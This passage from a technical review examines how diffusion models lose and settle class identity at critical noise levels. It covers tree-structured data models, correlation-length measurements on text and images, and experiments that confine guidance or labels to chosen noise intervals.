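Belief propagation is given all the rules, whereas a real denoiser has to learn them from examples. Sclocchi and colleagues call perfect denoising a strong assumption, but they say the theory reproduces the behaviour of a model trained on ImageNet. They also point to a similarity between belief propagation and the U-Net, the network used in many image diffusion models. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with "skip connections" that carry results from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage.

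Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, made this similarity precise for a related family of trees. The shrinking half of the network can compute the upward messages, because merging neighbouring positions corresponds to combining children into a parent. The enlarging half can compute the downward messages, copying each parent's result to its children. The skip connections supply the stored upward messages, which the downward pass needs to remove each child's own contribution from the message its parent sends back.

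Mei also proved a bound on the number of training examples such a network needs to come close to the ideal denoiser. With two possible values per symbol and at least three children per parent, the number grows no faster than about $d^8$, where $d$ is the number of visible symbols. For 1,000 symbols this factor alone is $10^{24}$, so the bound is too large to be a useful estimate. It does rule out exponential growth, like that of the number of possible symbol combinations, which is about $10^{301}$ for 1,000 two-valued symbols.

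The proof doesn't cover the Random Hierarchy Model, because it assumes that a parent's children are independent once the parent is known and that every parent can produce every child symbol. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a rule picks all the children together, and most combinations are impossible. The proof also concerns the network that fits the training data best, and doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. Mei notes that hierarchical data without the right correlations can be exponentially hard to learn, a difficulty that this kind of analysis can't detect.

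Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, prove a comparable result for masked diffusion with transformers, the networks behind most language models. The data need only be close to a mixture of several trees, and neither the network nor the sampler needs to be given the trees' shapes. The number of examples needed again grows polynomially. This proof, too, is about the best-fitting network.

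In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues trained transformers to remove Gaussian noise from 16-symbol sequences, which they generated from a four-level tree with a six-symbol alphabet. They chose transformers because *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) had studied how these networks approach belief propagation on tree data. They could then compare each network's output with the exact answer at every noise level.

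At high noise the networks nearly matched the exact answer, because little signal remained and both gave the overall frequencies of the symbols. They also agreed at very low noise, where rounding each symbol to the nearest valid value is enough. In between, the networks fell short, with the largest gap about 15% of the way through the noising process, though the gap shrank as the training set grew. The assumption of a perfect denoiser is therefore least accurate at the intermediate noise levels where distant symbols carry the most useful evidence. A network that misses this evidence should lose the class at a lower noise level than the ideal denoiser.

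### Objections to the tree

Photographs don't come from a fixed tree in which every part has the same number of subparts. Some researchers looked for a hierarchy in images directly, using wavelets, which are small wave patterns at different positions and scales, but the resulting graph of dependencies was not a tree. Sclocchi and colleagues reply that this may be due to the choice of wavelets as the hidden variables. Favero's thesis defends the tree as a minimal solvable model that predicts behaviour simpler models don't predict, and lists irregular trees as a next step.

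*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) takes that step for language. In its grammars, a symbol can have rules that produce two symbols and rules that produce three, so a sentence from an $L$-level grammar has between $2^L$ and $3^L$ symbols. The same sentence can also have several valid trees, with different classes at the top. But the paper studies how networks learn to parse such sentences, and the map $F$ assumes that the grouping of symbols is known, so it doesn't apply to them.

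The Random Hierarchy Model's ban on ambiguity is another weakness. A clean example in the model always has exactly one class, whereas a photograph may show something between a wolf and a dog. With ambiguous rules, $p = 1$ would no longer be a fixed point, so the class would be uncertain even without noise. A sudden drop could still occur, but it would start from a lower level. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains the restriction. If a grammar has random rules and no limit on ambiguity, its visible symbols are typically almost independent of each other and retain little trace of the hierarchy.

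These models also can't fully describe language because their rules are context-free, meaning that a symbol's possible strings don't depend on what surrounds it. Linguists have established that some sentence structures in natural languages require context-dependent rules. In a thesis, Favero acknowledges this and suggests using hidden variables that carry more information, or models that gradually depart from a tree.

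The threshold is also exact only for infinitely many levels. In the three-level tree above, the class value falls gradually, from 0.64 to 0.06 as the noise fraction goes from 0.60 to 0.85. Ten levels are enough for a steep drop. If each level merged blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a 256 × 256 image would have eight levels, but a photograph could have far fewer meaningful ones. A tree of moderate depth would produce a narrow but finite band, like the one in the forward-backward experiments.

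The model also has no equivalent of overall brightness or colour, so it can't explain any similarity in ConvNeXt's early layers that comes from a surviving blur of colour.

The theory doesn't predict the noise level at which ImageNet images lose their class, because the values of $v$, $m$ and $s$ for photographs are unknown. The comparison is therefore based on the shape and order of the curves. A stricter test would be to check which positions change together. When a hidden symbol changes, all the visible symbols below it can change at once, so changes in tree-structured data should come in blocks.

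## Measuring which parts of an image or text change together

If changes in tree-structured data come in blocks, the size of a block should show how high in the hierarchy the change happened. Sclocchi and colleagues based a measurement on this idea in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* and applied it to artificial tree-structured data, Wikipedia text and photographs.

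### From single changes to block sizes

The measurement starts with a forward-backward experiment. For each position $i$ in a text, the variable $\sigma_i$ is +1 if the restored token differs from the original and −1 if it is the same. The experimenter repeats the experiment many times on the same text, with new noise each time, and calculates how the changes at two positions vary together:

$$C_{ij} = \langle \sigma_i \sigma_j \rangle - \langle \sigma_i \rangle \langle \sigma_j \rangle$$

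The angle brackets are averages over the repeated runs. The experimenter then averages $C_{ij}$ over many original texts. The distance over which it fades is the correlation length. Adding up all pairs and dividing by the sum for single positions gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

The quantity $\chi$ is roughly the number of tokens that change together. If a text consists of eight-token blocks, and each block either changes completely or stays intact, independently of the others, then $\chi = 8$. If every token changes independently, $\chi = 1$.

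The correlation measures whether two positions vary together from run to run, not whether both change. If the noise is so heavy that two neighbouring words change in every run, their correlation is zero. The blocks can therefore shrink at high noise even though more of the text changes.

### Why a tree predicts a peak

In the Random Hierarchy Model, low noise flips only hidden variables near the bottom of the tree, so the blocks are small. Near the class threshold, variables at every level change in some runs and stay the same in others, which produces blocks of all sizes. Well above the threshold, the upper variables change in almost every run, so they add little variation between runs and the blocks shrink again.

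Sclocchi and colleagues calculated how fast the blocks grow near the threshold. Each level multiplies the distance from the unstable point $p^*$ by the slope of the map $F$ there, so the closer the noise fraction $\epsilon$ is to its threshold $\epsilon^*$, the more levels it takes before the hidden variables become either nearly certain or nearly random. Since $\ell$ levels span $s^\ell$ symbols, the correlation length is

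$$\xi \sim |\epsilon - \epsilon^*|^{-\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\log s}{\log F'(p^*)}$$

The correlation length becomes infinite at the threshold if the tree is infinitely deep. For $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, the slope is 1.44 and the formula gives $\nu \approx 1.9$, although Sclocchi and colleagues quote 1.78. With either value, halving the distance to the threshold multiplies the correlation length by between three and four.

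They tested this on a nine-level tree with 512 visible symbols, using belief propagation to restore the examples. The susceptibility peaked at a noise fraction of about 0.74, where the class transition occurs. At that level, the correlation between changes fell roughly as one over the distance across the whole sequence, and it fell faster at other levels. When they rescaled the distances by the predicted $\xi$, the curves for noise levels near the threshold overlapped, which is stronger evidence for the formula than the peak alone.

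With masking, the peak came when about 30% of symbols were hidden, again close to the class transition. On an eight-level tree, running the reverse process step by step with the exact score gave results that matched those from belief propagation.

### The same measurement on real data

The experiments on text and images used trained models, so the denoisers were no longer exact.

| Data | Positions | Originals | Runs per original | Susceptibility peaks at |
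|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, simplified noise | 512 symbols | 256 | 256 | Noise fraction 0.74 |
| Tree, masking | 512 symbols | 256 | 256 | 30% masked |
| Wikipedia text | 128 tokens | 300 | 50 | 60% masked |
| ImageNet photographs | 49 patches | 344 | 128 | 60% to 70% of the steps |

The text experiments used a masked diffusion language model by Sahoo and colleagues and passages from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One passage describes American soldiers under siege in the Korean War. With 10% of the tokens masked, isolated words changed, so that "food" became "tanks". With 50% masked, whole phrases changed. "The weather was hot" became "The border was secure", but the passage was still about North Korean attacks on a perimeter. With 90% masked, the passage became one about excavating a burial site.

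The correlation length rose with the masking fraction, reached 7 to 8 tokens at about 60% and then declined. The susceptibility peaked at the same point. The tree predicts this rise and fall, but the blocks are only as long as a phrase or short clause, whereas in the simulated tree the correlations at the peak extend across the whole sequence.

The method can also detect blocks only up to a limited size. Each run masks a fixed share of the tokens, so extra masking in one part of a passage means less elsewhere, which distorts the correlations between distant words. Sclocchi and colleagues therefore added up correlations only to a distance of 10 tokens. A change of topic affects all 128 tokens, a block too large for this sum to register.

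Wikipedia passages also have no class labels, so the peak could not be compared with a separate class transition. Kang and colleagues found their reversal between shallow and deep layers at about 80% masking, but they used a different language model and measured a different quantity, so the two results need not conflict.

Another drawback of comparing texts position by position is that a synonym counts as a change, and so does the same idea expressed a few words later. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examined masked diffusion models that had to include a given keyword in their output. The experimenters erased a keyword the model had already written to see whether it could still include it elsewhere. They interpret the results as evidence that the commitment to a keyword isn't tied to one position. A position-by-position comparison would miss this kind of stability.

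### Photographs

Pixels are a poor unit for measuring changes in meaning, so Sclocchi and colleagues used the image-text model CLIP. They divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide, and took the 768 numbers that CLIP's last layer produces for each patch. $\sigma_i$, which was previously +1 or −1, is now the distance between a patch's 768 numbers in the original image and in the restored one.

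As the noise increased, the patches that changed formed larger connected regions, which often corresponded to new objects or parts. The susceptibility peaked between 60% and 70% of the way through the noising process. For the same type of model, the class scores of a ConvNeXt classifier dropped at about 60%, so the peak roughly coincides with the class transition. This range corresponds to signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.027 to 0.007 on the linear schedule, and would correspond to about 0.5 to 0.25 on the cosine schedule.

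At the peak, the correlation between patches fell as a power of the distance, as in the tree. But patches in the same row are at most six steps apart, and a power law is hard to distinguish from other smooth curves over such a short range. CLIP may also create some of the correlation. Its layers combine information from all the patches, so a new object in one corner can alter the description of a patch whose pixels have hardly changed. Sclocchi and colleagues used only CLIP, and testing a second encoder with a different design would help show how much of the peak comes from CLIP.

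### The Gaussian control

Nearby pixels and nearby words are correlated in most data, whether or not the data is hierarchical. To test whether such correlations alone could produce a peak, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed a Gaussian random field, a random pattern made of independent waves whose power falls with frequency as $f^{-a}$, much as it does in photographs.

The frequency account is exact for this field. If a wave has power $S$ and the ideal denoiser multiplies it by $m$, then the original and restored waves are two independent draws from a distribution with variance $S(1-m)$. The variance of the difference between them is

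$$2S(1-m)$$

The process therefore redraws fine waves completely, while broad ones come back almost unchanged. The boundary lies at frequency $r^{1/a}$, where $r$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, so the typical width of a changed region is about

$$\xi \sim r^{-1/a}$$

The width grows with the noise until none of the original remains, and then the process redraws the whole pattern. In the simulation, the susceptibility also rose steadily through the last step.

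The derivation assumes that $a$ is smaller than the number of dimensions, which is 2 for images, but the exponents measured for photographs are between about 2 and 2.7. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the boundary frequency determines the width in either case.

Above the class transition, the changed regions therefore keep growing in the Gaussian field but shrink in the tree. Sclocchi and colleagues found that they also shrink in text and photographs, which is good evidence that real data contain structure that a Gaussian with the same spectrum lacks.

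Sclocchi and colleagues call the frequency account complementary to their own, because it concerns the geometry of pixels and theirs concerns objects and their parts. But they measured the Gaussian random field directly and the photographs through CLIP, so the two results aren't quite comparable. Zhang and colleagues ran forward-backward experiments on two large image models and found that the average error per pixel rose smoothly while the classification error jumped. Photographs might therefore behave more like the Gaussian field if the block measurement used pixels. Measuring the same restored images with both pixels and CLIP would settle this.

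### Peaks without a tree

Even if the Gaussian field can't produce a peak, other data without a hierarchy might. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies data with no parts or levels, where each example is drawn from a huge collection of random binary strings. The original string can be recovered if enough symbols survive the noise to rule out all the others, but not if so few survive that many strings match them.

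The change between these two cases is abrupt. It occupies a share of the noise range that shrinks roughly as $1/d$ with masking, where $d$ is the length of the string, and only as about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with Gaussian noise. As with the two Gaussian clusters, an abrupt loss of identity therefore doesn't by itself imply a tree.

Random strings can also produce a peak in the susceptibility, even though they have no hierarchy. Suppose that a string has 512 symbols, and that each position also carries a small independent detail, which the experiment changes 20% of the time. If the restored example has the original string, each position changes with probability 0.2. If it has a different string, half of the symbols differ, and the probability rises to 0.6. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between any two positions is 0.17, which gives $\chi \approx 86$. When the original string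 always returns, or never does, $\chi = 1$, so the susceptibility rises and falls around the transition.

In this example, the correlation is the same at every distance. In a tree, it weakens with distance, and the blocks grow gradually as the noise approaches the threshold. The way correlation changes with distance is therefore better evidence for a tree than the peak is. In the Wikipedia results, correlations weaken with distance, which rules out the single-string model. But a text made of independent eight-token phrases, each drawn from a long fixed list, would also show a peak and a correlation length of a few tokens. The text experiment is therefore good evidence for structure at the scale of phrases, but much weaker evidence for a deep tree.

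### Related measurements since 2025

Several groups have since looked for a growing length in diffusion models, but they measured different quantities. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the noisy images themselves in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*. They point out that the dependence between two noisy pixels can only fall as independent noise grows, so it can't reveal a transition. The susceptibility can still peak because it compares an original with its restored version, not two pixels of the same noisy image.

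They instead used conditional mutual information, which measures how much information distant pixels add about a pixel once its neighbourhood is known. In clean images of handwritten digits, the neighbours almost determine the pixel, so distant pixels add little. In pure noise, no pixel carries information about another. They found a clear peak in between, when noise made up 30% to 40% of the mixture, which corresponds to signal-to-noise ratios from about 5 down to about 2. The measure does not assume a tree structure, and it peaks at the noise levels where a denoiser needs to use the whole image.

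Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, tracked how dependence between pixels spreads in the image being generated, using networks that compute each pixel from a small neighbourhood. Early in generation, the dependence spread like a diffusing particle, so the distance it covered grew as the square root of $a$, the squared weight on the data in the mixing formula. This spreading doesn't require a hierarchy either.

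*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) presents the closest challenge to the tree interpretation. One of its test cases generates black-and-white patterns on an 80 × 80 grid, using a score that depends only on 5 × 5 patches, with no levels above the patch. Two uniform patches, all black and all white, together have 90% of the probability.

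Ambrogioni disturbed the samples with waves of different frequencies during generation, measured how strongly the sampler's drift responded, and inferred a correlation length from the responses. This length rose to a peak near the predicted critical noise level and then fell. It behaved similarly in a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing and in EDM2, a large ImageNet model. It stayed roughly constant in a control with only two possible images, whose exact score uses every pixel at once.

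A local score and a symmetry between black and white can therefore produce a peak in a correlation length without a tree. Ambrogioni cautions, though, that this inferred length isn't a directly observable correlation, and that in finite systems these transitions are crossovers without a true divergence. A forward-backward experiment on the patch model would show whether the size of the blocks that change together peaks at the same noise level.

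## Interventions and internal measurements at chosen noise levels

The block measurements show which parts of an image change together, but not what decides the class. Interventions test this more directly by changing the generation process only within one band of noise levels and checking whether the finished image changes. Most act on the class label or text prompt, usually through classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images match a label.

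### Classifier-free guidance

To generate a chosen class, the sampler gives the denoiser a label $c$ at every step. One network usually learns to work both with and without labels, because the training program leaves the label out for 10% to 20% of the examples. At each step, the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the two estimates of the clean image:

$$D_w(x) = D(x) + w\,\big(D(x \mid c) - D(x)\big)$$

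At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary labelled estimate. When $w > 1$, it exaggerates the difference the label makes. The same formula holds for the scores, and by Bayes' rule the difference between the two scores is the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$. Guidance therefore pushes the sample in the direction that makes the class more probable.

With an ideal denoiser, guidance changes the estimate only while the class is still uncertain. Suppose the data are at +1 and −1 and the label means "+1". The estimate is then always 1 with the label and $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ without it. For a guidance weight of $w = 2$ and a noisy reading of $x = 1$, the guided estimate is 1.76 at a noise variance of 4, far outside the data. At a variance of 0.25 it is 1.00, because the reading already reveals the class and the label adds nothing.

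### Skipping the early steps

The earliest intervention in this line removed the noisiest steps. Raya and Ambrogioni started the reverse process from pure Gaussian noise at a later step than usual, trying starting points from step 1,000 down to step 50 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, faces and ImageNet. The FID stayed about the same or improved until the starting point fell below a threshold, and then it got sharply worse.

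They turned this into a faster sampler, which starts from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the noisy data at the chosen step. With five denoising steps on 32 × 32 pixel faces, the FID fell from 40.92 to 14.79. With ten steps on 64 × 64 faces, starting at step 400, it fell from 36.66 to 23.79. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025) ran a larger test in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*. They used a statistical test to find the step at which noisy images become indistinguishable from Gaussian noise, and started sampling there. For the image model DiT-XL/2, this cut 250 steps to 175 with no measurable loss of quality (an FID of 3.37 against 3.42).

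So the early steps contribute little. But the threshold marks where noisy images stop resembling pure noise, which would also happen in data with a single Gaussian peak and no classes. Raya and Ambrogioni also looked at the landscape between pairs of generated images and found that it split into two valleys well after the FID threshold. They suggest that real data have several such splits, an early one that shifts the whole distribution and later ones that separate individual images.

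### Guidance in a limited interval

Samplers traditionally used the same guidance weight $w$ at every step. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) set $w$ above 1 only between two noise levels and kept it at 1 elsewhere. They searched for the best weight and interval on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels.

| Model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, limited interval | Interval (noise st. dev.) | Interval (signal-to-noise ratio) |
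|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 13 to 0.12 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 28 to 0.39 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 8.7 to 0.96 |

The models scale their data differently, so the intervals are only roughly comparable. EDM2-XXL needed guidance at just 6 of its 32 steps. At high noise, guidance pulled images towards a few standard layouts per class, and at low noise it made little difference. Restricting guidance improved results mainly by making the images more varied. Switching guidance on or off at one step at a time underestimated the harm it does, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

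The best interval also depends on how image quality is measured. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the FID's image classifier with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, the best interval for EDM2-XXL moved to noise standard deviations of 0.60 to 5.00. The image model Stable Diffusion XL has no comparable benchmark, so they chose 0.28 to 5.42 by eye.

Later work has mostly refined the schedule. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes two later schedules, one that fades guidance out towards both ends and one that decays it exponentially. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had earlier tried smooth weights and found no gain. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) applied the idea during training, omitting guidance in the noisiest 30% of the process. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule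 Optimization* (2026), moving guidance between high, middle and low noise changed the layout and local details of example pictures.

Guidance at low noise can also do harm. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that strong early guidance reduces variety in overall composition and strong late guidance reduces variety in details. In one set of pictures, a schedule that increased guidance late produced nearly identical cars. The mean squared difference between samples was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under constant guidance.

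The gain in FID doesn't show that the class settles within the useful interval, although *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that the interval fits its calculation of the speciation time. In these experiments the model receives the label at every step, and only the exaggeration of the label's effect is confined to the interval, so the class could settle before guidance begins. Testing when the label matters requires removing it at some steps.

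### Giving the label for only part of the process

Zhang and colleagues did this with DiT-XL, which takes an ImageNet class label, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which takes a text prompt. Both models denoise a compressed version of the image, and time $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise.

The first experiments were forward-backward experiments, which used 40 noise levels, a ResNet-50 classifier and, for DiT-XL, 40 runs at each level. The classification error jumped at about $t = 0.5$ in DiT-XL and very close to $t = 1$ in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the error per pixel rose smoothly.

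Converting both thresholds to signal-to-noise ratios would probably remove much of the difference between them. If DiT-XL follows the linear schedule, $t = 0.5$ is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.085, which is $t = 0.77$ on the flow-matching scale of Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 3 also generated images twice as wide, and adjusting for that raises the equivalent $t$ to about 0.87. The remaining gap, from 0.87 to 1, could reflect a stronger model, as Zhang and colleagues expect.

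DiT-XL generated a recognisable golden retriever when it received the label "golden retriever" only between $t = 0.7$ and $t = 0.2$. When it received the label only outside that band, the image was much worse, although local textures could still look plausible. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the corresponding band was 0.6 to 1.0.

To locate the effect more precisely, they gave the label only in a window of width 0.1 and moved the window along the process, generating 500 images per position. Classification error and FID relative to images made with the label always on were both lowest when the window began at about 0.4. This is expected if there is a critical window. At higher noise the label only makes its class more likely, and the unlabelled steps that follow can undo this. At lower noise the image has already settled into another class. Both measures were poor at every position because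 the label was missing for 90% of the process, so only the location of the minimum is informative.

The best window for guidance depends on the data. *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) applied guidance only within 100 steps of a chosen step and found that its effectiveness tracked a change in a mathematical description of the noising process. That change came around step 400 for CIFAR-10 and step 700 for the face dataset CelebA-HQ. The later step for faces agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that facial attributes survive very heavy noise.

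### Cutting off distant parts of the image

Zhang and colleagues also asked when the model needs information from the whole image. DiT-XL divides a 256 × 256 image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and uses attention to pass information between them. Without retraining the model, they restricted each patch's attention to patches within $r$ rows and columns. With $r = 3$, a patch can receive information directly from a square 112 pixels wide. The class label still reached every patch.

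When attention was restricted this way at every step, the model produced a patchwork of small dogs that blended smoothly into one another, each about as large as the attention window. Zhang and colleagues compare these pictures with the novel images that other researchers attribute to local denoising. Restricting attention everywhere except between $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.7$ gave a more coherent dog than restricting it only in that interval. Moving a band of unrestricted attention through the process again gave the lowest error near $t = 0.4$.

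In forward-backward experiments, the restricted models also lost the class abruptly, and their thresholds moved towards that of the full model as $r$ grew. The image's class therefore seems to require long-range information at about the noise levels where the label matters. However, the network was not trained with restricted attention, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar internal states. Information can also travel beyond the restricted range by passing between neighbours from layer to layer.

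### Why the internal gap and the outcome disagree

These experiments look at finished images. Zhang and colleagues also measured the network's output at single noise levels. Their conditioning gap is the size of the difference between the scores with and without the label:

$$\lVert s(x \mid c) - s(x) \rVert$$

Their locality gap applies the same measure to full and restricted attention. Both gaps were largest at about $t = 0.2$ in DiT-XL and were concentrated near pure noise in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Zhang and colleagues treat this alignment as evidence that the two transitions are linked.

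In DiT-XL, however, the gaps peak at $t = 0.2$, while the class is lost at $t = 0.5$. On the linear schedule, these are signal-to-noise ratios of about 1.9 and 0.085, a 23-fold difference. If the noisy image at $t = 0.2$ already determines the class, the label adds no information, and an ideal model's gap should be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DiT-XL is inefficient because it relies on the label and on distant patches where it needs neither.

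The unit of measurement may be partly responsible. A difference between two estimates of the clean image enters the score multiplied by $\sqrt{a}/(1-a)$. This factor is about eight times larger at $t = 0.2$ than at $t = 0.5$, so small disagreements between estimates produce large differences in the score at low noise. This happens even with an exact denoiser. For two data points, the conditioning gap in the score is largest at a separation ratio of about 3.5, where two copies of a sample already agree about 95% of the time. The density splits at a ratio of 1, so this explains only a 3.5-fold shift. The same factor multiplies the locality gap, so it could also help the two peaks line up. The agreement between the two kinds of window experiment is better evidence for a link because it doesn't depend on units.

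The models' results could also differ because the models predict different quantities. DiT-XL predicts the noise, while Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity, the difference between the noise and the clean image. If the measured gaps are differences between raw outputs, the same disagreement about the clean image shrinks to zero at pure noise in DiT-XL but keeps its full size in Stable Diffusion 3.

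Another likely cause is that the network learns to predict without a class label from only a small share of the training examples. If these unlabelled predictions are poor at low noise, the gap measures their errors more than uncertainty about the class. This would also explain the guidance results. On the linear schedule, the best interval that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found for DiT-XL/2 runs from about $t = 0.10$ to $t = 0.26$, which includes the peak of the conditioning gap but is far from the class threshold at 0.5. Their images were also twice as wide, and correcting for this would move the interval even further from 0.5. Guidance in this interval probably corrects the rendering of an image whose class is already fixed.

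Another reason not to expect agreement is that the transition has more than one theoretical definition. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the time when a sample commits to a class from the time when the density changes shape. For the change in shape, it also distinguishes the time when the curvature at the original peak changes sign from the time when new peaks first appear away from it, and these two times need not coincide.

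### Measuring uncertainty about the class

An information measure avoids the choice of units. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, use the entropy of the class given the noisy image:

$$H(c \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)\Big]$$

It is zero when the noisy image determines the class and largest when it reveals nothing. As the noise grows, the entropy rises, and the noise levels where it rises fastest are those where the class is being lost. Handke and colleagues derive the exact rate, which can be rearranged as

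$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{g^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x \mid c) - s(x) \rVert^2$$

where $g^2$ is the rate at which the process adds noise. The right side contains the square of the conditioning gap that Zhang and colleagues measured, so the two measurements are closely related, but the factor $g^2$ supplies the correct weight at each noise level. For two data points, the entropy changes fastest per tenfold change in the signal-to-noise ratio when the separation ratio is about 1.5, close to the point at which the density splits.

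Handke and colleagues estimate class probabilities while a trained network generates an image. At each step, they update the odds by comparing how well the labelled and unlabelled predictions account for the next state. To study one class at a time, they start from even odds between that class and the unlabelled model, which stands in for all the other classes.

Handke and colleagues applied this to EDM2-XS, a small ImageNet model. For most classes, the entropy changed within a single band of noise levels in the middle of the process, which differed between classes. "Tiger shark" settled at higher noise and over a wider range, while "paintbrush" settled at much lower noise. They suggest that classes that settle early depend on coarse statistics of the image, and those that settle late depend on fine structure. Because the bands differ, a curve averaged over all classes would look more gradual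 than the curve for a single class.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added an attribute. Blue walls and a black-and-white style settled early, while a window and a cat settled later. The cat settled later than the wall colour even though it is a higher-level feature, so the order here follows the size of the affected area, not the level of meaning. This agrees with the frequency account and with Georgiev and colleagues' finding that a blouse's colour can settle as abruptly as an object.

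Handke and colleagues then measured how guidance shifts these curves. Guidance applied in the interval that gives the best DINOv2 score moved the loss of uncertainty to higher noise, so each sample's class was settled sooner. Guidance in the interval that gives the best FID had much less effect, because most of the uncertainty had already gone. They conclude that guidance in this second interval mainly refines features within a class, which supports the explanation above for DiT-XL/2.

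The estimates depend on how accurate the network's predictions are at every noise level. An inaccurate unlabelled model would distort the entropy estimate, just as it distorts the conditioning gap.

Ramachandran and colleagues use a simpler measure that needs no network. They add noise to images of each class and compare the largest eigenvalues of the classes' covariance matrices. Two classes "merge" at the step where these eigenvalues differ by less than 1/400 of the largest eigenvalue in the clean data. Any smoothly shrinking difference falls below a fixed cut-off at a single step, so crossing it doesn't show that the mergers are discrete transitions, as they describe them. The method also leaves out differences between class averages, so two classes that differ only in their averages count as merged from the start.

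The merger times are still useful in practice. Ramachandran and colleagues used them to set a separate guidance interval for each class, which gave DiT-XL/2 an FID of 2.86, compared with 3.22 for an interval found by search. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reached 2.40 with the same network, so either the baseline was weak or the two scores aren't comparable.

A diffusion model trained with class labels can classify a picture by adding noise to it, denoising it with each candidate label in turn and picking the label that gives the smallest error. This test doesn't rely on image quality. Leaving out the noise levels above the merger raised ImageNet accuracy from 55.0% to 57.9%. Giving more weight to the noisier of the remaining levels, and dropping the cleanest ones, raised it to 65.3%. The noise levels just below the merger therefore seem to distinguish the classes best.

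### Building the order into an image model

Changing a trained model at chosen noise levels can break it in ways unrelated to the class. Some researchers instead train models with the coarse-to-fine order built in. In *Semantics Lead the Way*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) represent each image by two sets of numbers. The semantic set is a compressed version of DINOv2's output, and the texture set comes from an ordinary image compressor. The model denoises both, keeping the semantic set ahead by a fixed offset in time. At the end, the program discards the semantic set and decodes the image from the texture set alone.

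The best offset between the semantic and texture sets was 0.3, on a scale where the whole process takes 1. For example, when the semantic set is at 0.65 on the way from noise to data, the texture set is at 0.35, so their signal-to-noise ratios differ about 12-fold. Each row below adds one component. The models were trained for 400,000 steps on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
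| Baseline | 8.17 |
| Internal features trained to match DINOv2 | 7.08 |
| Semantic set added, denoised in step with texture | 5.24 |
| Semantic set 0.3 ahead | 3.03 |

An offset of 0 means both sets denoise together, and an offset of 1 means the semantic set finishes before texture begins. Both did worse than 0.3. Pan and colleagues attribute the worse result at 1 to a training mismatch, because the model learns to draw texture from perfect semantics but has to generate from its own imperfect ones. The offset also improved ReDi, an existing method with a similar pair of sets, from 5.33 to 4.41.

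The controls show that the timing matters, since the models with and without the offset have the same components. They don't show that ordinary diffusion models settle meaning first, or that they need to. The semantic set is an extra signal that a standard model doesn't have, and the tested offsets, from 0 to 1, never put texture ahead. FID is also computed from a classifier's features, so it may favor designs that get class-like features right early more than a person would. Falck and colleagues' models generate all frequencies together and performed about as well as standard ones on CIFAR-10. A gain in image quality shows that a design helps a particular network, but several mechanisms could produce that gain.

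Building the coarse-to-fine order into generation can also save computation. In *Efficient Coarse-to-Fine Diffusion Models with Time Step Sequence Redistribution*, Tai and Wu (2026) generate a small image first, enlarge it, add noise and finish at full size. This cut computation by about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on photographs of churches, with almost no loss of quality. The early steps therefore need little resolution, as the frequency account predicts.

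### Building the order into a text model

Masked diffusion models for text usually hide tokens independently, so at high noise only scattered tokens remain. Li, Shi and Yan (2026), in *When to Plan, When to Polish*, vary the size of the hidden unit with the noise level. Their method hides single tokens when less than 30% of the text is masked and blocks of about 16 consecutive tokens above 70%. In between, the block size grows steadily. Each token is still hidden with the same probability as under independent masking. Generation follows the same rule, filling in whole blocks early and single tokens late.

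The test used 50,000 artificial passages for training and 500 for evaluation, each following a hidden, ordered list of topics. "Early" in the table refers to partly finished texts.

| Version | Topics covered, final | Exact topic order, final | Topics covered, early | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.8% | 2.0% | 28.7% | 99.7% |
| Block generation only | 54.5% | 0.3% | 56.9% | 89.0% |
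| Block training only | 58.6% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 19.8% |
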